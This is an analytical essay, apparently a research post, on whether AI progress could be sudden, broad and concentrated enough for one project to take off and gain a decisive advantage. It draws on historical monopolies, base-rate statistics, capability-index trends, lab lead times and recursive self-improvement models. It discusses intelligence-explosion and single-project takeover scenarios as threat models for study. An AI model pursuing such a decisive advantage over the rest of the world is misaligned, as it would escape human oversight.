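At first the United States had very few bombs. According to figures its government later declassified, it had 2 at the end of 1945, 9 a year later, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Several people who replied to Christiano thought this was too few to defeat the Soviet Union. The new jet fighters could have shot down many of the slow bombers. The Soviet army could have responded by invading Western Europe, and the United States couldn't have used its whole stockpile at once without disarming itself.

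Some American planners also expected the Soviet Union to need another ten or twenty years to build a bomb. They didn't know their advantage was about to end, so they had less reason to use it.

Christiano disagreed. His best guess was that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would give a decisive strategic advantage, but a two-year lead probably wouldn't. He thought the United States probably had such an advantage and chose not to use it. A reply in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* supported this view by citing John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on the bomb and wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union before it had nuclear weapons. Another reader argued that counting bombs understates their power, because a single aircraft that got through could ruin a city.

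The stockpile figures make a quick American victory before 1948 look very unlikely. Christiano's view is more plausible by the summer of 1949, but the American monopoly was almost over by then. The monopoly also didn't stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin from June 1948 until May 1949. Paul Avey's *Tempting Fate* examines the American-Soviet confrontation and others in which only one side had nuclear weapons, such as China's with the United States.

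Still, another country in the same position might have been able to dominate the world, even though the United States didn't. A government willing to kill millions of people without provocation might have tried. One of Christiano's readers thought the bomb was a poor guide to AI, because bombs took years to produce in quantity, whereas a finished program is easy to copy.

### How do other advances score?

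The table scores the bomb and ten other advances. "Sudden" means a large, robust jump, and "broad" means the advance improved many different abilities or most of the economy. "Concentrated" means only one project, firm or state had it for at least a year. The one-year threshold is arbitrary, since a takeoff lasting weeks would require only a much shorter lead.

| Advance | Sudden | Broad | Concentrated |
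|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Yes | No | Yes, 4 years |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Yes, on an exponential curve | No | Yes, 41 years |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Yes | No | Yes, 15 months |
| Superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Yes | No | No |
| Extreme-ultraviolet chipmaking machines, 2019 | Uncertain | Uncertain | Yes, over 6 years |
| Watt's steam engine, 1769 | Uncertain | Yes, but decades later | Yes, 31 years by patent |
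| Printing, fifteenth century | Uncertain | Yes | No |
| Electricity, from about 1880 | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Human culture | Uncertain | Yes | Uncertain |
| Farming | Uncertain | Yes | No |
| Industry | Uncertain | Yes | No |

The bomb, the missile and the Great Eastern were all sudden and concentrated, but each was narrow. Watt's engine seems to have been concentrated at first and broad only later. By the time it affected much of the economy, the patent had expired and anyone could build one.

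The chipmaking machines are hard to score on breadth. Better chips improve a vast range of products, but the machine itself does one job.

Human culture is the only advance in the table that might have all three properties. But "sudden" here could mean thousands of years, and the first people to have it were a whole society rather than a single project. The surviving evidence can't settle how sudden or how concentrated it was, so counting it as a yes would require generous assumptions about both.

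All eleven advances are in the table because they are famous or score well on at least one property. They show which combinations of properties have occurred, but a rate calculated from them would be misleading.

### How rare is the combination?

The probability that an advance has all three properties is

*P(all three) = P(sudden) × P(broad, if sudden) × P(concentrated, if sudden and broad)*

The historical studies give some support for setting the first number at about 10 percent, though that figure is the chance that a technology jumps at some point in its history. The other numbers below are made up to show how much they matter.

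| Assumption (illustrative) | Sudden | Broad, if sudden | Concentrated, if both | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated properties | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| Properties that tend to occur together | 10% | 50% | 50% | 2.5%, or 1 in 40 |
| Properties that tend to exclude one another | 10% | 5% | 5% | 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000 |
| Sudden advances often broad, but rarely concentrated | 10% | 50% | 5% | 0.25%, or 1 in 400 |

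Hanson is right that advances that are sudden, broad and concentrated at once can't be more common than the rarest of the three traits. But their frequency also depends on how the traits are correlated. If each trait occurs in 10 percent of advances, the share with all three could be anywhere from zero to 10 percent, the maximum being reached if the same advances have all of them.

### Do the three properties tend to occur together?

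The reply to Hanson that suddenness and breadth are correlated makes most sense for advances that improve the process of invention. Most technologies don't do this, but self-improving AI would, and human culture perhaps did.

Among ordinary technologies, none of the ten large, robust jumps that Grace listed immediately improved a wide range of abilities. This is evidence against broad jumps being common. If half of all such jumps were broad, the chance of finding none in ten would be about 0.1 percent, but if a tenth were broad, it would be about 35 percent.

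That comparison isn't entirely fair. AI Impacts looked for jumps in single measures, such as height and speed, so it was more likely to find narrow ones. The ten cases also aren't fully independent. Even so, anyone who uses the 50 percent figure for AI needs a reason from outside this history to think AI is unlike past technologies.

Suddenness is easier to connect with concentration. When an advance is far ahead of everything else, rivals have nothing similar to build on. Jumps also seem to be more common where few people are attempting them, so whoever succeeds may have no serious competitors, as with the Great Eastern. And fewer organisations can attempt a project that needs enormous spending before it produces anything, as the atomic bomb did.

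On the other hand, a success shows others what is possible, as Hiroshima did for the Soviet Union and the first ceramic superconductors did for physicists around the world. The discovery that makes a jump possible may also reach several groups at the same time, as fission did in 1939. A modest positive correlation between suddenness and concentration seems plausible, at least for leads of a year or two, but the well-known cases are too few to establish it.

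A broad advance is probably harder to keep concentrated, because a technology with many uses has many potential buyers, and its owner can usually earn more by selling it than by hiding it. Customers then learn what it can do, employees leave to start competing firms, and governments take an interest. Electricity and printing, for example, both spread widely.

One good argument supports the opposite correlation. An AI project whose system was good at many things could use it to earn money, protect the project's secrets and make further discoveries, without depending on customers or outside experts. Most broad technologies couldn't do this for their owners. Watt's steam engine, for example, could pump water but couldn't run his company or design a better engine.

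The last number in the formula is the share of sudden, broad advances that are also concentrated. It is the hardest to estimate because there is no clear historical example of an advance that was both sudden and broad.

### How much can we learn from finding no cases?

Suppose someone checked 50 technologies, the number on Sempere's list, and found none with all three properties. If the true rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of finding none is *(1 − p)^50*. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

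*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8 percent*

Dividing three by the number of cases gives a rough upper limit on the rate at 95 percent confidence. For fifty technologies without a single example, that limit is 6 percent, so the rate could be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 40. A search of fifty would find no examples about 95 percent of the time at the lower rate and 28 percent of the time at the higher one, so finding none favours the lower rate by a factor of only a little over three. Ruling out 1 in 40 at the same confidence level would take about 120 technologies without an example, and ruling out anything above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000.

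The upper bound also assumes that the person checking would recognise every case. If they would miss half, perhaps because the advances were prehistoric or secret, the bound doubles to about 12 percent.

The choice of reference class affects the result far more. The next table shows the upper bound for five classes, assuming that none of their members had all three properties. The bounds are illustrative, because nobody has checked every member and it is unclear whether human culture had all three.

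| Reference class | Cases | 95% upper bound if none qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Innovations in Buera and colleagues' database | 54,079 | 0.006% |
| Technologies on Sempere's list | 50 | 6% |
| General-purpose technologies | 24 | 12% |
| AI Impacts' large, robust jumps | 10 | 26% |
| Culture, farming and industry | 3 | 63% |

The first class gives a very low rate, but it includes thousands of minor gadgets that could never have transformed much, so it is a poor guide to an advance that people already expect to be important. The last class contains the most important advances, but it has only three cases, which is too few to rule out much.

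Every general-purpose technology is broad by definition, so the 12 percent is an upper limit on how often broad technologies are also sudden and concentrated. It therefore applies directly to an advance already assumed to be broad, without multiplying by the chance of breadth. However, a technology must start out crude to count as general-purpose, which biases this class against sudden advances. Lowering the limit to 1 percent would take about 300 general-purpose technologies, far more than economists have counted.

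## How sudden, broad and concentrated has AI progress been?

AI has improved very quickly since 2023, and on many kinds of task at once. But on the best available index, no model arrived more than about two years ahead of the trend, and rivals usually matched each new record within a few months. The index covers only models that outsiders could test. In 2026 Anthropic withheld some of its most capable models from the public, so the leading project may be further ahead than the public record shows.

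### Games and images

AI Impacts found no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate in the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet's advance in labelling images in 2012 was also smaller than that. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay that checks the two men's predictions against later events, credits AlexNet's success mainly to computing power. AlexNet's programmers used graphics chips, which let them train a much bigger network in about a week.

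Yudkowsky thought the Go program AlphaGo Zero was much better evidence of sudden progress. It improved very quickly without redesigning itself, so he concluded that something like foom didn't require self-improvement. Hanson answered that such programs were too narrow to show much. Yudkowsky objected that if Hanson was waiting for general systems, people might not discover he was wrong until it was too late.

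Language models are far more general than a Go program, so their progress is now a partial test of Hanson's claim that broad systems improve steadily. If he is right, the models' overall ability should show few large jumps.

### Did reasoning models bring a jump?

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score for each model. Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is by comparing models that took several of them. Globaia's *The Acceleration*, a web page that charts the index, notes that the scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

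The best candidate for a jump came in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In Epoch AI's figures from September 2026, GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024, so the record rose by about 3.0 points a year. Less than three months later, o1-mini scored 136.6. The years-of-progress formula gives

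*D = (136.6 − 130.0) / 3.0 − 0.23 ≈ 2.0 years*

The other model, o1-preview, scored 135.8, which would make it 1.7 years early.

These results depend heavily on the earlier rate, which comes from just two models. Epoch also fitted a straight line through ten record-setting models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which rises by about 6 points a year. o1-mini was only seven or eight months ahead of that line. But several of the ten models came out after o1-mini, so nobody could have drawn the line at the time.

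GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a 90 percent interval from Epoch of 120.8 to 130.1. If the score was at the bottom of that range, the earlier rate was about 7 points a year and o1-mini was eight months early. At the top, the record didn't rise between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the earlier rate was zero and can't be used to calculate how early o1-mini was. Epoch also recalculates every score as it adds models and tests. In the edition that Globaia used in November 2026, GPT-4's score had fallen to 122. This change alone doubles the earlier rate, and would more than halve the jump if o1-mini's score stayed the same.

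A reasonable estimate is therefore half a year to two years of progress, far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate jump. At 3 points a year, a ten-year jump would have needed more than 30 points at once, about what the record gained over the following 22 months. But a jump of eight months still isn't trivial, given that the foom scenario lasts weeks or months.

The index has other weaknesses. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report only their best results, a problem it reduces by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. It also acknowledges that developers can train models to do well on particular benchmarks, which is harder to correct. Finally, the index can't show whether GPT-4 was a jump, because there are too few reliable scores from before 2023.

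### A faster pace since 2024

The evidence that AI progress has sped up is clearer than the evidence for any sudden jump. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. It also found that growth in another measure, METR's time horizon, sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. METR evaluates AI systems, and its time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

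The April date is five months before the first reasoning models came out, so either the estimated date is imprecise or something else had already started to speed up progress.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the change more carefully. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to a hyperbola, to the earlier part of each dataset and checked which best predicted the following six months. On three of four measures (the capabilities index, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and progress two to three times as fast.

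In Epoch's later figures, the trend line for reasoning models began 4.7 points above the older line in September 2024. By June 2026 it was about 18 points above where the older line would have been if it had continued. The initial jump accounts for about a quarter of that gap, and the faster pace accounts for the rest.

The acceleration may have had more than one cause. Over the same few months, developers also let models use more computing power to answer each question and relied more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Epoch AI couldn't separate the effects of these changes. Some of the smoother accelerating curves also fitted individual measures well, so the sharp break may be partly a result of fitting two lines.

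Years of past progress are an awkward unit for measuring sudden jumps in a field that moves this fast. Globaia gives the doubling time of METR's time horizon as 129 days since 2023. At that pace, ten years of progress would multiply the horizon by more than 300 million. A jump of that size would take an AI from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person about 38,000 years without a break. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it could not tell how large a jump beyond that point was.

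Progress may have sped up again recently. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the capabilities index, 24 points more than GPT-5 had scored fifteen months earlier, or about 19 points a year. Globaia leaves open whether the latest rise was a one-off or the start of faster progress.

Globaia also summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic from the same month, which used Anthropic's own version of the index. The scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen by about 29 a year since. METR put the ratio of the two rates at 1.9, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR added other companies' models. If Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025, part of its faster progress was catching up. Alternatively, other companies' earlier models may have been better tuned to these tests, which would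 make 1.4 too low.

### Why do single tests leap when the index doesn't?

Scores on some individual tests have risen much more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without special training. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best AI score was 0.5 percent in March 2026, 30.2 percent in July and 62.7 percent in September. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch's hardest set of mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026, although Epoch corrected the problem set between those dates.

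Part of the explanation is that a percentage score doesn't rise evenly with ability. Epoch's mathematics index assumes that the chance of a correct answer is

*1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))*

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose *a* is 1, all the questions are equally hard, and the best model's ability rises by two units every year. If that ability starts four units below the difficulty of the questions, the best model will score 2 percent at first, then 12, 50, 88 and 98 percent in the following years. The score rises by 76 percentage points in the middle two years, even though ability rises steadily throughout.

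The ARC-AGI-3 scores fit this pattern well. Under the same assumptions, a score of 0.5 percent corresponds to an ability 5.3 units below the difficulty of the test, 30.2 percent to 0.8 below and 62.7 percent to 0.5 above. Ability therefore rose by about 1.1 units a month until July and 1.0 a month from July to September. Three scores can't establish a trend, and the puzzles aren't really all equally hard. But a test can go from nearly impossible to mostly solved in six months while the underlying ability improves at a steady pace.

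A model's score can also depend heavily on how testers set it up. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent, but on the same day it scored 99.9 percent when the foundation ran it with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory. Comparing the higher score with those from March or July would make progress look more sudden than it was, because the set-up was different.

Other leaps are probably real but narrow. If developers find a better way to train models on one kind of puzzle, scores on that puzzle test can rise by 60 points while most others barely change. In a plain average of 50 tests, such a leap would add only 1.2 points. The capabilities index isn't a plain average, but it also combines many tests, so no single one has much influence. Hanson expected this smoothing from broad systems, but it would fail if one innovation raised most of the scores together.

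### How broad are the gains?

Scores have risen together across different kinds of tasks. Globaia reports figures from Stanford's 2026 AI Index on four tests of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The tests cover using websites, typing commands into a computer terminal, operating ordinary software, and cybersecurity. The best models scored between 1 and 20 percent on these tests in 2024, and between 66 and 93 percent by the time of the 2026 report.

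Some of this breadth comes from the models' shared design. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out that nearly all leading systems use the transformer, and that an improvement to it would help with speech, language and images. This is closer to the single method with wide effects that Yudkowsky expected than to the thousands of specialised parts that Hanson expected.

But scores that rise together don't prove that one innovation raised them. A new model usually combines many changes, such as more computing power, better data and separate training for programming, mathematics and using a computer. All of its scores might improve because its developer worked on each skill separately. The capabilities index can't show whether this is the reason, because giving each model a single number assumes that ability is general.

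The acceleration since 2024 looks less general than the overall rise. Of the measures Epoch AI examined, only WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch thinks developers may not have trained their models for such restricted conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a modest change.

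The three measures that did speed up rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Problems in these fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress may have been slower in work where good answers are harder to recognise, such as strategy or management. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also covers EBR-bench, a test whose results suggest that AI systems struggle to learn from experience.

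AI's abilities can differ widely even within one job. In a study that Globaia describes, Epoch divided the work of researchers and engineers at leading AI companies into 62 tasks and estimated how much of each AI typically does. AI already leads in writing and reviewing code, producing training data and starting training runs. People still decide what to work on, which models to release and how to divide up computing power, and AI only helps them think. Epoch calls these ratings best guesses, and they are based on normal practice, so AI might be able to do more than companies currently let it.

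So AI is already much broader than the atomic bomb, but it still isn't good at some of the skills the foom scenario requires, including some that a project would need to outmanoeuvre the rest of the world.

### How long do leads last?

OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score on the capabilities index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus narrowly overtook it in February 2024. According to Epoch AI, 17 models held the top position from then until June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. The longest stay was 98 days.

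Epoch counts a change in the lead whenever a company overtakes its own earlier model, which makes the competition look closer than it was. The table combines each company's turns in the lead, using Epoch's scores from September 2026.

| Company | Model that took the lead | Date | Time in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 352 days |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 40 days |
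| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 72 days |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 84 days |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | September 2024 | 200 days |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 16 days |
| OpenAI | o3 | April 2025 | 216 days |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 23 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 180 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | At least 84 days |

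Between February 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI was in front about 80 percent of the time. Its competitors passed it several times, but most of their leads lasted only a few weeks. (By November 2026, Globaia counted 12 changes of company.)

Lead time, the time from a record until a different company releases a model with a higher score, is more relevant to foom than time at the top. For records set between February 2024 and April 2026, the median lead time in Epoch's data is about three months, with a range from 16 days to seven months. Small score differences can change these lead times, and many of those differences are within the margin of error. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 came within 0.1 points of GPT-5.2 Pro's score after eight weeks, but no rival passed that score for 18 weeks.

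Reasoning models were the closest thing to a sudden and broad advance in this period, but they spread at about the usual speed. The Chinese developer DeepSeek was the first company to beat o1-mini's score, with its R1 model, released 130 days after o1-mini. Google passed the more powerful o1 after just over three months.

These leads are much shorter than the three-year median for the nine historical cases. But a lead of three months would still be long enough for a takeoff lasting weeks, if the leader had the breakthrough at the start.

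Open-weight models, which anyone can download, aren't far behind either. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points on the index. At the long-run pace of 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months of progress. The frontier was rising faster than that in early 2026, which may partly explain why the lag was only four months. Epoch also sees some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to benchmarks, so the true gap could be larger.

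According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. A more recent Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, scored 157 in July 2026, a little over four months after an OpenAI model passed that score.

Improvements in AI haven't stayed within one project, though Yudkowsky expected in 2008 that incompatible designs would keep them there. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges that Hanson was clearly right about this, since designs became standard and improvements now pass easily from one system to another. The essay also counts the importance of computing power against Yudkowsky, who thought that a desktop computer from 2008, or even from 1996, could probably run a mind about as intelligent as a person's. The need for large amounts of computing power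 makes a secret project in a basement less plausible, but it doesn't prevent one rich company from pulling ahead.

### The models that outsiders can't test

Public scores show when a company released a model, but the company may have been using it privately for months before then. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities without human help. Selected partners had been using it to find and fix bugs before any public release. Epoch's table for its study of leading models lists an early version of Mythos Preview, but without a score on the index.

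The effects of Mythos may have been visible anyway. In June 2026, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Epoch AI thinks AI was probably finding them at scale, though the timing alone isn't enough to tell how many were due to Mythos.

In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it described as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use. On a different index, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), Fable 5 started nearly 5 points ahead of any other company's best model. Anthropic then suspended access and later restored it, so for a time the public couldn't use the highest-ranked model.

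Fable 5's safeguards also affected its public scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that on about 8 percent of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index, Fable 5 passed the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Independent testers couldn't evaluate the related Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic didn't release it to the public.

If Mythos Preview was already as capable at the beginning of April as Fable 5 was in June, Anthropic had a lead that the public record missed. Mythos Preview would have been 4 points ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro, the best public model at the time, on Epoch's index. That is three to four months of progress at the long-run pace. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro came within a point of Mythos Preview's assumed score on 23 April, so OpenAI would have closed most of the gap in about three weeks. If Mythos Preview was much better than Fable 5, the lead was larger.

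METR's assessment of Anthropic is unusual because it covered unreleased models. METR's figure for the increase in pace was higher than one Anthropic had published, mainly because it included newer, unreleased models. If scores are rising by 29 points a year, a three-month delay before release puts public models about 7 points behind, twice the gap at the older pace. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

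We also don't know what unreleased models the other companies have. If all the companies have unreleased models of similar quality, withholding them widens the gap between these companies and everyone else but doesn't put any one company far ahead of its rivals.

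## How far does the historical record tell us what AI will do?

The argument from history to AI has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Advances that were sudden, broad and concentrated at once have been very rare, and there may never have been one.
2. AI belongs in the same class as the technologies in that record.
3. A sudden, broad takeoff inside one project is therefore unlikely, unless there is strong evidence specific to AI.

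The first premise holds up fairly well. The second is easier to dispute, because few technologies have done much of the research that improved them, and by late 2026 AI was doing some of that research at the leading companies. This is a good reason to expect faster progress than history alone would suggest, but a weaker reason to expect one project to get far ahead of all the others.

### Does choosing a reference class settle the answer?

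The 2023 essay *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that Hanson has no rule for when a historical trend applies. Its example is a 100-megaton bomb exploding over New York. To work out whether humanity would survive, people would calculate the energy released and the damage it did, not look at how long past economic transitions took. They would reject economic history as the wrong tool if the calculation showed extinction within minutes, but might consult it if the damage was milder. They therefore need the causal analysis first to know whether the trend is relevant.

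Hanson replied in the comments that his critic offered no other basis for estimating rates, only an appeal to uncertainty. He also pointed out that part of the critic's argument was circular. The critic had said the owners would fail to control the AI because it would be so intelligent, but it would become that intelligent only after the takeoff they had failed to notice.

The critic is right that the choice of reference class matters a great deal. But a causal model of AI also needs numbers, most of which have to come from past research. A sensible compromise is to choose past cases that involved feedback, since that is the mechanism that is supposed to cause the takeoff.

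Feedback loops are common in technology. For example, computers help engineers design computers, and machine tools make machine tools. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* points out that such loops very rarely become fast and strong enough to dominate everything else. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) This record gives a low starting estimate of the chance that AI's feedback loop will become dominant, but it also suggests measuring how strong that loop is.

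AI Impacts collected the main arguments that AI is more likely to jump than other technologies, and found none of them convincing. At the time, it had confirmed only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress, and it called the base rate "extremely low". It answered several of the arguments by saying that if the feature of AI they cite caused jumps, jumps would be common in other technologies too. Its finished investigation found far more jumps, which somewhat weakens those answers, though it deliberately looked for jumps and so may overstate how common they are.

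### The leap from apes to humans

Yudkowsky's best-known argument for a sudden gain comes from human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor perhaps six million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards. Yet humans have developed technology that took them to the Moon, far beyond the stones chimpanzees use to crack nuts. If fairly small changes to a brain made that much difference, small changes to an AI might too. A related argument is that a human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, so an AI with a few times more computing power might be disproportionately more capable.

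AI Impacts shares Christiano's objection that evolution wasn't selecting for technology, and adds that early humans may not have been much better than other apes at surviving and reproducing. It infers that someone who had bred apes for human-like achievements would probably have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like us but somewhat worse. Developers do train AI for useful work, so we should expect a series of somewhat worse versions before transformative AI.

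Language models have fitted this prediction so far. Each generation has done many of the same jobs as the next, but less well. This evidence covers only the range of ability that AI has already reached, though, and a threshold could still lie above it.

Another reply is that individual intelligence may not explain most of the gap, because language lets people build on one another's discoveries. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly note that modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors and are far more powerful because of knowledge and tools. This explanation fits the fact that our species lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed.

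Knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because a chimpanzee raised among people doesn't learn to read or repair an engine. Something about the human brain had to make accumulated knowledge possible. If today's AI lacks an equivalent ability, adding it could bring a large and broad gain.

The argument from brain size is weaker. AI Impacts replies that if extra hardware brought outsized gains cheaply, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it before they reached human-level AI. Developers have done roughly that, increasing the computing power used in the largest training runs about 4.5-fold a year since 2010.

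Even if the comparison with apes is sound, it suggests only that a gain could be sudden and broad. It gives no reason to think that just one AI project would cross the threshold.

### One missing insight

If general intelligence depends on a simple method that nobody has found yet, its discovery could come in one step and turn mediocre systems into very capable ones almost at once. AI Impacts lists some reasons to suspect that intelligence is simple. For example, it evolved relatively quickly, and the kinds of thinking needed to play Go may be nearly enough for many other intellectual tasks.

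Alternatively, researchers may already have the key method. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, may need only adjustment and more hardware. If so, progress should mostly follow the growth of computing power.

AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things and few of them caused jumps, so anyone who expects a jump in AI would need to show that intelligence is unusually simple even among simple inventions. That's a fair demand, but the reply treats all simple inventions alike, and an insight into learning could improve nearly everything an AI does.

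Current systems struggle to learn efficiently from experience, so this ability is a plausible candidate for a single missing breakthrough. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that one breakthrough would provide it in every setting, noting that language models can already learn from a few examples in a prompt, but only for some tasks. It may take many separate advances.

A simple idea is also harder to keep from competitors, because a one-line trick could leak in a conversation. Reasoning models were the closest recent equivalent to a new insight, and a competitor matched the first of them in about four months. For the discovery to produce foom, the team that found it would have to gain a decisive lead before anyone else heard about it or worked it out, so the takeoff would also have to be very fast.

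### Other reasons to expect a jump

AI Impacts considered several further arguments and answered each of them.

| Why AI might jump | AI Impacts' reply |
|---|---|
| A developer that has one advanced AI can quickly run many copies. | The copies replace slightly worse software, which also ran in many copies. |
| Finding and training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so there will be hardware for a huge number of copies. | The same reply applies. |
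| The first AGI may start at a high level on some measure that nobody had tracked. | An important gain would also appear in older measures, such as the ability to make a profit. |
| An AI that can finally replace a worker will be far better than people at parts of the job. | People can use the machine's strengths earlier, as drivers use navigation software. |
| Steady improvement may suddenly make something possible, as when a boat can first reach the next island. | If crossing a threshold is very valuable, people will spend more to cross it sooner, and the cost will offset much of the gain. |
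| The step from slightly worse than people to slightly better could be worth a great deal. | People vary widely in skill, and AI will overtake them at different tasks at different times. |
| AlphaZero, a program that mastered several board games, may already have been a jump. | One case says little about the rest of AI, especially if few people had been working on that measure. |

The reply about thresholds is the least convincing, because the first nonstop transatlantic flight and the first intercontinental missile were both sudden jumps despite heavy spending on aircraft and rockets.

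Copying can't create a jump by itself, but, as AI Impacts acknowledges, it can make an existing one much larger. For example, a company that found a way to automate AI research could apply it across all its computers within days.

### How strong would the feedback have to be?

CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes two views of using AI in AI research. Some people think it is the beginning of I. J. Good's loop. Others compare it to programming languages and spreadsheets, which made researchers more productive without causing an intelligence explosion. The two views differ in degree, so in principle someone could measure the difference.

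*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong the loop would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without extra researchers or computers. It starts from algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can reach the same ability with half the computing power. If a 1 percent rise in efficiency makes new discoveries come more than 1 percent faster, progress keeps accelerating, and if the effect is smaller than that, growth gradually slows. This percentage plays the same role as *p* in the equation *dy/dt = y^p*. In industries from farming to semiconductors it has been well below 1, because ideas get harder to find.

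AI adds a second loop, since better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up the search for better algorithms. With this loop included, acceleration sustains itself if

*return to research × effect of ability on research × effect of algorithms on ability > 1*

The first term compares the growth of efficiency with the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1. The third term is about 6.5, because in past models, multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 (the number *e*) added roughly 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the product of the three terms to exceed 1, the middle term must be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that each extra point must raise research productivity by more than about 15 percent.

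A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds 6.5 points of ability. The next gain will come just as quickly only if those points multiply research effort by 2.7.

Nobody has measured the middle term properly. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025. AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity when the older model came out, but Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. That gives

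*ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.09*

or about 9 percent per point. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, so on this evidence the loop was not yet sustaining itself.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came over the last eight points, the latest figure would be about 17 percent, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues do think the effect is getting stronger. The threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on growth rates that the companies mostly don't publish.

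Several things could also stop the loop after it starts. Testing new ideas takes computing power, which AI researchers can't increase by thinking alone. Good training data may run short. AI might also improve quickly at tasks a computer can check, such as optimising code, without getting better at choosing what to study. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. So far such systems have mainly found the easier improvements, so their early success may not continue.

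Two of the economists wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the evidence for any one bottleneck was not overwhelming and that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What changed in late 2026?

AI companies have already reported that large shares of their work are automated. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's figure that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent five months earlier. Such figures don't show how much faster the research went. If AI does a quarter of the work and people do the rest at the same speed as before, the total time falls by at most a quarter.

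The best evidence on pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released in November. It found that the company's progress had nearly doubled in speed. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. METR also saw no evidence of bottlenecks big enough to prevent further acceleration, though people still controlled the research.

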